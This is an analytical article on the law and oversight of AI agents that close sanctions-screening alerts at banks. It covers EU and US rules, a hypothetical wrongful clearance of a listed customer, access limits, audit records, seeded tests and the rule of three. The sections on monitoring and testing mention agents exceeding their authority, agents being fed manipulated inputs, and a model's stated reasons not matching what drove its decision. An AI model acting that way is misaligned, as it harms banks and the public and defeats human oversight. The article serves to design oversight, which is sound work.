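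EU lawmakers observed that most flagged payments turn out not to involve a listed person, and that these false alerts make instant transfers unreliable, according to JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*. They therefore moved the check from the payment to the customer. Each bank must screen its own customers immediately after any new or amended EU asset freeze, and at least once every calendar day, under a rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5d Screening of PSUs by PSPs that offer instant credit transfers* (2024). While an instant payment is under way, the two banks may not check the payer and the recipient against the EU asset-freeze lists again.

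Banks may still screen instant payments for other reasons, such as checking OFAC's lists, but they must do it within the ten-second limit. A language model could help only if it were very fast. The slowest model in Huyut's experiment took a median of 9.4 seconds per alert. An agent that makes several model calls in a row would usually be too slow.

Daily screening also makes it important to store earlier decisions, so that analysts reopen an alert only when the customer's data or the list entry changes. When Starling rescreened all its customers, it got one alert for every 73. At that rate, a bank with 300,000 customers would have about 4,100 alerts, and reviewing them all again each day would take 82 analysts handling 50 a day each.

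This makes a wrong clearance more dangerous. If an agent clears Tarek Selmani on Monday and the bank stores the decision, Tuesday's screening won't flag him again. The recipient's bank won't check him against the EU lists when he sends an instant payment either, because it relies on his own bank to have done so. The ten-second limit rules out a manual check of each payment and gives banks a strong reason to take care over alerts on customers, but it doesn't require a person to handle those alerts.

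### American rules regulate the result

OFAC's regulations prohibit dealings with designated persons and require firms to report blocked property and keep records. They don't specify how firms must screen or who must review an alert. OFAC described human intervention as critical in 2015, but in non-binding guidance.

OFAC states in *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (May 2019) that its regulations don't require a formal compliance programme. It strongly encourages one with five components: management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *New OFAC Guidance On Compliance Programs* (2019) that the framework isn't a regulatory requirement and prescribes no specific controls.

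In its framework, OFAC nevertheless assumes that people will run the programme. It expects firms to have experienced staff, train them at least once a year, and have controls that pass on possible violations to "appropriate personnel". Firms that use software should choose and calibrate it to suit their risks and test it routinely. Testers and auditors should be independent of the people who run the programme. If they find a weakness, the firm should immediately put another safeguard in place until it has found and fixed the cause. A firm could meet all of these expectations while using an agent that clears routine alerts and escalates the rest.

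OFAC also lists the causes of past violations. Some firms hadn't loaded updates to the sanctions lists, or their software didn't recognise alternative spellings such as "Kuba" and "Soudan". Others had no formal process for escalating risky customers. A bank that hands its reviews to an agent without fixing these problems could commit the same violations.

Firms have a financial reason to follow the framework even though it is voluntary. OFAC may reduce a penalty if the firm had an effective programme at the time of the violation, and may take the programme into account when it decides whether a case is "egregious". In PayPal's settlement, OFAC classed the transactions on Kursad Zafer Cire's account as egregious, which added $17 million to the base penalty. They would have added about $3,500 if OFAC had treated them like the 350 non-egregious transactions, for which it set the base penalty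 at about half the money involved.

New York comes closest to regulating who reviews alerts. Part 504 of the rules of its Department of Financial Services applies to banks chartered or licensed by the state, including the New York branches of foreign banks, and to some other firms, such as money transmitters. They must maintain a programme to stop payments that OFAC prohibits. The programme may be manual or automated, but they must test it end to end before and after introducing it. The tests should cover, where relevant, the input data, the matching logic, the results, and whether the lists and thresholds suit the firm's risks. Such a test would probably have revealed that Starling was screening against 39 names.

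Each April, the board or a senior officer must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies. The programme must have qualified staff or outside consultants who are responsible for running it, including reviewing alerts and deciding what to do about them. A bank could argue that someone who supervises an agent is responsible for its decisions without confirming each one. An officer would still be unwise to certify a programme in which nobody understands why the agent clears alerts.

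Banking supervisors offer little further help. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, worked with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace its guidance on the risks of statistical models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also excludes fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory.

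| Tool for reviewing alerts | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that compares birth dates | No |
| Machine-learning score based on past alerts | Yes |
| Language model or AI agent | No |

The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning score but not an agent, whose decisions are usually harder to predict. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on applying model guidance to banks' anti-money-laundering systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves.

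Sanctions law still applies when a bank uses agents, even though the guidance leaves them out. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that OFAC has no separate regime for AI and applies its existing rules whatever technology a company uses. The omission may also have little practical effect, because the guidance isn't enforceable and the OCC says that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. A bank could apply the guidance's main principles to an agent anyway, by testing the agent before use and monitoring its results. The agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including agents, so more specific guidance may follow.

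### When an agent clears a listed customer

Suppose that in late 2027 both OFAC and the EU have listed Tarek Selmani, and he applies for accounts at banks in Chicago and Vienna. Both banks use the same vendor's agent and let it close alerts. The agent treats the one-year difference between his birth date and the one on the list as proof that he is someone else, and doesn't open the passport scan, which shows the same passport number as the list. Each bank opens the account automatically, and four payments of $10,000 arrive before anyone notices.

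In Chicago, the bank is liable for the four payments, even if the agent or the vendor was at fault, because American sanctions law imposes strict liability. It may be able to recover some of its loss from the vendor under their contract. At $377,700 per violation, the maximum penalty is about $1.5 million. If the bank reports itself and OFAC calculates the base penalty as it did for PayPal, that penalty would be about $755,000 in an egregious case and $20,000 otherwise. The bank would have a better chance of the lower figure if it had tested the agent with small date errors and could explain why it still trusted the agent than if it had relied on the vendor's marketing claims.

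An analyst who confirmed the agent's proposal would be unlikely to face a penalty herself. OFAC warns that it may pursue individuals, but the cases it describes involve supervisors, managers and executives who played a central part in violations, and some of them hid what they were doing.

The Vienna bank has a possible defence that the Chicago bank lacks. EU sanctions regulations, such as Regulation 269/2014 on Russia, generally exempt a firm from liability if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaching them. The defence would be weak here because the software had raised an alert and the bank had the matching passport number in its own files. It would be stronger if Tarek had used a convincing false passport under another name.

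The Vienna bank may also have broken Article 76(5), because it took on a flagged applicant without any human intervention. This would be a separate breach from handling his money, even if the agent's decision had been right. Under the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, firms remain fully responsible for compliance when they use outside services, such as an agent bought from a vendor. They also may not outsource work in a way that seriously hinders supervisors from retracing what they did.

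Both banks would need much the same records, although they would use them to prove different things.

| Record | Use in Chicago | Use in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| List entry and customer data at the time | Shows what the bank knew | Shows whether it had cause to suspect a match |
| Agent's steps, decision and reasons | Helps find the cause and other customers affected | Documents the decision and its justification |
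| What any reviewer saw and did | Shows how the controls worked | Shows whether the human intervention was meaningful |
| Tests of the agent | Support a claim that the programme was effective | Help show that the checks suited the risk |

The agent's stated reasons aren't enough, since Qwen's explanations in Huyut's experiment were often correct when its decision was wrong. A record of which files the agent opened would show whether it had looked at the passport, whatever it wrote afterwards.

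OFAC also requires banks to keep records for at least ten years, while the EU regulation requires five years from the end of the customer relationship. After that, the bank must delete the personal data unless other EU or national law provides for a longer period. Suppose Tarek closes his Vienna account in 2028, before anyone notices the mistake, and some of his payments passed through an American bank. The Vienna bank might have to delete his file in 2033, while OFAC could still ask for records of those payments until 2038. An EU or national authority can order the bank to keep a file for up to five more years, but only if the authority needs it to fight money laundering or terrorist financing.

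## Oversight and audit when an agent closes alerts

Neither American nor EU law specifies in detail how a bank should supervise an agent that closes alerts. The most specific official advice so far is a framework the OCC published for its examiners in November 2026, less than seven months after leaving AI agents out of its guidance on models. The OCC (2026) suggests stricter controls where the possible harm is greater, however simple or advanced the technology. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, an agent that closes sanctions alerts needs strict controls, even though each closure looks like clerical work.

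The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks therefore have to work out most of the details themselves.

### Five controls on one alert

Suppose the Chicago bank gives Tarek Selmani's alert to an agent with better controls. The alert would meet them in roughly this order.

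| Control | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to files and tools | The agent relies on another customer's file or changes data | It misreads the right file |
| Fixed rule for birth dates | A model treats a small difference as a conflict | The record contains a larger error than the rule tolerates |
| Escalation of doubtful names | A model takes a spelling variant for a different name | Nobody has told the software that the variant exists |
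| Check of the decision against the reasons | The agent clears an alert that its own findings say to escalate | The findings are wrong but support the decision |
| A person's decision before a freeze or a report | An innocent customer loses access to her money | The person agrees without looking |

The bank should build limits on the agent's access into the software that runs it, because a model might not follow an instruction in its prompt. The agent needs to read Tarek's file, the list entry and the bank's policy, and to mark the alert for clearing or escalation. It doesn't need to edit his birth date, change the alert threshold or release his money. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system for money-laundering alerts that filters records by customer and access rights before passing them to the model. A filter like this would stop the agent from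 clearing Tarek because of another Selmani's passport.

Limited access also reduces the damage an agent can do if it exceeds its authority or if somebody manipulates the information it reads. US regulators are asking banks about the first risk, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes the second.

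The date rule needs three possible results: the dates conflict, they are compatible, or there is no usable date. The third is needed because the FCA found placeholder dates in customer records. If a clerk entered 1 January 1900 for a customer whose birth date was unknown, a simple rule would find a conflict with every entry on the list and always clear the customer. The rule should treat such dates as missing. In Tarek's case, the rule would find that 14 March 1979 is compatible with 14 March 1978, and the agent couldn't overrule that result.

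The bank also has to define a doubtful name without relying on the agent's confidence, since a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. It could keep a table of known transliterations that groups Tarek, Tariq, Tarik and Tareq, and escalate any alert where the two names being compared are in the same group, unless the birth dates conflict. It could do the same when the names are in different scripts. At first, a cautious bank would have a person review every alert that depends on the name. It could relax this for clearly different names, such as Karim and Tariq, once its own tests supported the change.

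It is simple to program a check that the agent's decision follows from its reasons. In Huyut's experiment, there are three possible findings on the name and three on the date, which make nine combinations. The policy requires escalation in four of them, where the name is the same or a variant and the date is a match or a minor discrepancy. If the agent clears an alert with one of these four, the software escalates it instead. This would have caught most of Qwen's misses but none of DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek's decisions followed from its mistaken findings.

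Torres and her colleagues also check whether the stated reasons actually drove the decision. They change one fact and run the model again to see whether its decision and reasons change accordingly. If the agent's stated reason for clearing Karim Selmani was that Karim is a different name from Tariq, a bank could change his first name to Tariq and repeat the review with everything else the same. If the agent still cleared him, it would have had some other reason.

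A well-documented decision still needs testing, because an agent can cite real documents and still make poor decisions. Torres and colleagues tested their system on synthetic alerts. It scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations, 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims and 0.76 for changing its answers coherently when the facts changed, but its F1 score for escalation was only 0.62.

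If the agent escalates Tarek's alert, a person must decide whether to freeze his account and report him. Tarek could empty the account during the investigation, so the bank should restrict it immediately. The FCA describes a retail bank that released transactions between identifying a possible match and restricting the account. Another bank put a marker on a frozen customer's account but didn't cancel the linked products, so a card payment and an internal transfer still went through. The temporary restriction has to cover card payments and internal transfers too, and it needs a deadline, because the customer may be innocent. According to Steptoe, the OCC's examiners may ask whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A reviewer with 200 cases to finish by the evening may have the information and authority but not enough time to intervene.

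### Sampling the alerts the agent cleared

Even with these controls, the agent will clear some designated people. Many banks already recheck a sample of closed alerts and could do the same with an agent's work, though a sample can miss some of these errors.

Suppose the bank has 100,000 alerts a month, of which 10 are true matches. The agent clears 95,000 of the alerts and misses 2% of the true matches, or one every five months on average. This assumes that true matches are much rarer than the 1% that vendors' figures imply, but most firms in the FCA's returns had found none in years.

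An analyst now rechecks 1,000 of the cleared alerts, chosen at random. The chance that her sample contains a missed match is about

0.2 × 1,000 / 95,000 = 0.0021, or 0.2%.

Checking the sample at 50 alerts a day would take a reviewer 20 days a month, and she would find a missed match about once every 40 years. Even if the agent had cleared all ten true matches, about 90% of samples would contain none of them, so a sample without misses is almost no evidence that the agent is safe.

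The sample is much better at finding faulty reasoning. Suppose that in 0.5% of its clearances the agent takes the birth date from the wrong document. Almost none of those customers are on the sanctions list, so nearly all the decisions are right, but the same mistake would clear a designated person. A sample of 1,000 clearances would contain about five such cases and has a 99% chance of containing at least one. The analyst will find them only if she checks whether the evidence justified clearing the customer, because checking only whether the customer is on the list will almost always confirm the agent's decision.

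A bank can also take more of its sample from the riskier clearances. Suppose that 2,000 of the 95,000 clearances involve a customer who shares the listed person's day and month of birth but not the year, and that all the misses are among them. Checking 1,000 of those 2,000 would find one miss every ten months instead of every 40 years. But this depends on the bank guessing correctly where the misses are, so part of the sample should remain random.

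Clearances deserve priority, as Huyut argues, but investigators can also wrongly clear escalated alerts. Sampling is far better at finding their misses than the agent's. The 5,000 escalated alerts contain 9.8 true matches on average. If investigators wrongly clear a tenth of these, a second reviewer who rechecks 500 escalated alerts has about a 10% chance each month of finding one. A sample of escalated alerts can also show whether the agent escalates customers with certain kinds of names for no good reason.

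### Seeded tests and the rule of three

The bank can measure the agent's miss rate only by planting known matches, as with analysts. The FCA built its own tool to run similar tests on firms' screening systems, according to its *Sanctions systems and controls*.

If the agent misses a share p of true matches, and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all of n planted matches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

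(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If analysts or an agent review 300 planted matches without a miss, the bound is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted matches without a miss.

The bounds are higher if the agent misses any.

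| Planted matches missed | Upper 95% bound with 300 planted | Upper 95% bound with 3,000 planted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

A test seeded with known true matches is much more likely to reveal the agent's misses than a random sample of cleared alerts. If the agent misses 2% of true matches, there is a 99.8% chance that it will miss at least one of 300 planted matches, but only a 0.2% chance that the monthly sample of 1,000 cleared alerts will contain a miss.

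How low the bound should be depends on how many designated people the bank meets. With 120 true matches a year, a 1% miss rate means 1.2 misses a year, and a 0.1% rate means one about every eight years. Comparing costs doesn't settle the question when matches are so rare. At $50 a review and $377,700 a miss, the invented bank would spend $5 million a month to review all its alerts and lose about $3.8 million by missing all ten matches. Clearing every alert unread would therefore save it money, but OFAC called PayPal's conduct reckless for much less than that.

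An agent's greatest advantage over human reviewers may be that it can be tested faster. At the speeds measured in the TikTok Pay study, 3,000 planted cases would take people 600 hours to review and one agent less than 25. A bank can therefore require a level of evidence about an agent's performance that would be hard to gather for its analysts.

The bank should choose the pass mark before the test and record every attempt. If the pass mark is catching all 300 planted matches, an agent with a 0.5% miss rate has a 22% chance of passing. If the bank repeats the test with new cases, the same agent has a 71% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, without having improved.

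### Making planted cases resemble real ones

The rule of three gives a bound only for the kinds of case in the test. If all 300 planted customers have names spelled exactly as on the list, a perfect result is little evidence of how the agent handles Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Splitting the 300 evenly among six kinds of name would be better, but the bound for each kind would then be about 6%. A bank that wants a 1% bound for each kind needs 300 planted matches for each, or 1,800 in total.

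The cases also have to be independent. A bank could produce 3,000 cases by taking 100 listed people and making 30 slightly different versions of each person's record. If the agent misjudges one person's name, though, it may get all 30 versions wrong, so the bank may learn little more than it would from 100 cases.

The rest of a planted customer's file needs as much care as the name. Real customers have incomplete addresses, old passport scans and years of transactions. If the planted customers all have new accounts and no payments, an analyst will soon recognise them, and an agent may respond to the same signs. The test should include some cases with no birth date and some where the agent has to find the document containing the decisive evidence. It should also include innocent customers, because otherwise an agent could pass by escalating everyone.

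To avoid a mistake like the one in Huyut's test data, the bank should run its date rule on the planted cases and investigate any that the rule clears. It also has to make sure that no planted case leads to a real freeze or report.

If the bank plants test cases as finished alerts in the queue, it tests only the agent. If it enters the planted people as customers, it also tests the list, the data feeds and the name matching, and would notice if the software screened against only part of the list. The bank should then calculate the result as a share of all the planted people. The FCA's 90% for exact names is a share of alerts, so it doesn't show how many planted names raised no alert.

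### What the audit record should contain

When a test or a sample reveals a mistake, the bank has to find out how it happened and which other customers it affected. The US regulators' questions include whether banks can clearly track and audit their agents' decisions, according to the unnamed sources quoted by Khaleej Times. For Tarek's alert, the record could look like this:

| Item | Contents |
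|---|---|
| Inputs | His name, birth date and passport details, as the agent received them |
| List version | The date of the SDN List and the full text of the Selmani entry |
| Model version | The model, its settings, the prompt and the policy in force |
| Tool calls | Every file the agent opened and every search it ran, with times and results |
| Reasons | Name a variant, date a minor discrepancy, and the evidence for and against clearing |
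| Decision | Escalated, because neither the name nor the date allowed clearing |
| Reviewer | Who decided, when, what she saw, and whether she disagreed with the agent |

The software around the agent should write most of this record, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. The record should also include failed steps. If a passport scan didn't open, an auditor needs to know that the agent decided without it. Torres and colleagues require their model to list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence, which makes gaps easier to notice.

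Torres and colleagues give every piece of evidence a fixed identifier and a date. A bank should also store a copy of what the agent read, not just a link, because OFAC may later change the list entry and a news site may delete the article. The bank can't reconstruct the decision by running the agent again, because the model may give a different answer.

With 95,000 clearances a month, the bank also has to store the reasons in a form that software can search. Suppose it discovers that one version of the agent treated one-year differences in birth dates as conflicts. If the record has separate fields for the model version, both birth dates and the ground for clearing, the bank can find every affected customer in minutes. Otherwise, somebody may have to read thousands of written explanations.

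### Retesting after a change to the model

A test result applies only to the version the bank tested. Steptoe reports that the OCC recognises this problem for systems whose behaviour changes through model updates, new prompts or changes by an outside company. Huyut, who used models hosted by a research service, warns that such a service can change the version. A bank that runs an open model itself decides when to change it. A bank that rents a model should get a contract that fixes the version or at least guarantees notice of changes.

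The bank should repeat the seeded test before it puts a new version of the agent into use. A small test may not reveal that the new version misses more. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 2%, the expected misses among 300 planted cases would rise only from three to six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 3,000 cases, they would rise from 30 to 60. Some cases should be new each time, because developers who keep correcting the agent's mistakes on the old ones may improve its score without making it better at other cases.

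As a second test, the bank can run last month's 95,000 cleared alerts through the new version without letting it act on them. If the two versions disagree on 0.5%, people can read all 475 of those alerts. Some may involve designated people whom the old version missed. The bank should also rerun the escalated alerts, because if the new version would clear a true match, that is a strong reason not to install it.

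A changed prompt or policy needs the same treatment as a new model, as does a new matching rule or list supplier, since these determine which alerts the agent receives. The FCA found that some firms retested with their vendors after changes to lists or matching logic, while others tested little and couldn't easily detect altered names.

### False hit lists and the carpet importer

The bank also has to decide how long a clearance lasts. Many firms keep what OFAC calls a false hit list, a record of customers who triggered an alert but turned out not to be sanctioned. The software then suppresses further alerts on them. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance*, issued in October 2015, calls this practice common and legitimate, but says firms need procedures for reassessing the entries.

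OFAC published the guidance together with a decision about M&I Bank. The bank had put a customer on its false hit list while a general licence, a standing permission for a whole class of dealings, allowed carpet imports from Iran. OFAC later revoked the licence, but the customer stayed on the list. According to Dinsmore's *OFAC Issues False Hit List Guidance*, OFAC alleged that the bank then processed prohibited transactions in 2011. Steptoe's *OFAC Finding of Sanctions Violation Prompts Guidance on False Hit Lists* reports that the bank received no alerts about these transfers and that OFAC imposed no penalty.

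The customer's connection to Iran was real, but a licence made it legal for a while, so the customer wasn't an ordinary false positive. The bank could have recorded the licence as the reason for suppressing the alerts. Then, on the day OFAC revoked the licence, it could have searched for every entry that relied on it.

False hit lists also make wrong clearances last longer. If PayPal had put Kursad Zafer Cire on one after the first alert, the alert that finally led it to stop him might never have appeared. An agent that clears 95,000 alerts a month could add more than a million entries a year. At the invented bank's miss rate, two or three of those entries would suppress further alerts on a designated person.

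A safer design suppresses an alert only for one customer, one list entry and the data that the agent compared. If any of these changes, the alert comes back. OFAC's suggestions cover most of the cases:

| What changes | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| OFAC adds or amends an entry that resembles a cleared customer | Let the new alert through |
| OFAC ends a licence or introduces new restrictions | Amend the false hit list where needed |
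| A customer's address, birth date, ownership or business changes | Review the customer's entry |
| Nothing | Review the list periodically, under the oversight of sanctions staff |

OFAC didn't mention changes to the agent in 2015 because banks had no agents then. But when a bank discovers a fault in one version of its agent, it should reopen the clearances that depended on that version, even if neither the customer nor the list has changed.

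Reopening every clearance after every change would bring back much of the work that the list saves. When an authority corrects the punctuation in an entry, the bank doesn't need to review every customer it has compared with that entry. A new alias, birth date or passport number does call for a review, because it could turn a justified clearance into a miss. Suppose the bank had cleared a customer named Tariq Selmani because his birth date conflicted with the only one in OFAC's entry. If OFAC then added his birth date as an alternative, the reason for clearing him would be gone.

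### When the bank has to switch the agent off

The bank needs to decide in advance what would make it suspend the agent. Reasons could include a missed match in a seeded test, a sudden change in the share of alerts the agent clears, or an unexplained day without alerts. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework covers procedures for suspending AI systems and reversing harmful actions. To reverse a wrong clearance, the bank would reopen the alert and restrict the account, but it may not be able to recover payments that have already left.

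A policy of falling back to manual review is hard to carry out. In the invented example, 100,000 alerts a month is about 4,760 each working day, which would need about 95 analysts handling 50 a day each. A bank that had kept only ten analysts for escalated cases would be more than 21,000 alerts behind after one week.

The fixed date rule could keep much of the process going, because it doesn't depend on the model. If enough alerts had usable birth dates for the rule to clear 80% of them, about 950 a day would remain, which is enough work for 19 analysts. If the fault is new, the bank could also return to an earlier version of the agent that had passed its tests. If it still had too few reviewers, it would have to hold payments, starting with the alerts most likely to be real, which would delay innocent customers. Letting payments through without review would avoid the delay but defeat the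 purpose of screening.

The FCA describes a retail bank that had no effective alternative when its external screening system failed, and thousands of payments queued without screening. A bank could discover this weakness before a real failure by switching the agent off for a day and seeing how far behind its staff fall. The exercise would also give analysts practice at routine reviews, practice that they may otherwise lose once the agent does nearly all of them.

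### Who should test the agent

A bank that buys an agent usually receives the vendor's own test results. Sardine's *The Agentic Oversight Framework* shows why these aren't enough. Sardine, which sells software for preventing fraud and financial crime, ran its agents at several financial institutions for more than three months. A compliance officer must confirm each decision. The agents resolved about 55% of the more complex cases, such as sanctions alerts and reviews of negative news, and passed the rest to people.

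Sardine says that in some cases its agents reached 100% precision, compared with less than 95% for human reviewers. It reports 100% for decisions to approve new customers, which means that every customer the agent approved deserved approval. Like agreement with analysts, this measure is weak because almost any system will score close to 100% when designated people are rare.

Sardine measures accuracy by comparing the agent's proposals with the officers' decisions, and an alarm goes off if accuracy changes. This works as long as the officers check each case. If they begin to approve everything, measured accuracy rises to 100% and stays there, even if the agent makes mistakes. The bank would detect this problem by planting matches among the alerts, because it already knows the right answers for those.

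The people who validate the agent should therefore be independent of those who built it and of those whose budget depends on its savings. They should choose the planted cases and not show them to the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the agent to pass. They also need the authority to delay the agent's launch or withdraw it. The OCC's April guidance on models covers validating products from outside companies, so a bank that chose to follow it for agents would test a vendor's agent too.

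Many firms may find this difficult. The FCA saw firms that relied too heavily on vendors' assurances and did too little of their own testing. A small bank may have nobody who can build thousands of realistic test cases. It could hire an outside tester, or split the cost with other banks and share the cases, since synthetic customers based on public lists contain no customer data. But shared cases wouldn't have the same gaps and errors as the bank's own records, so the bank would still need to add some cases that do.
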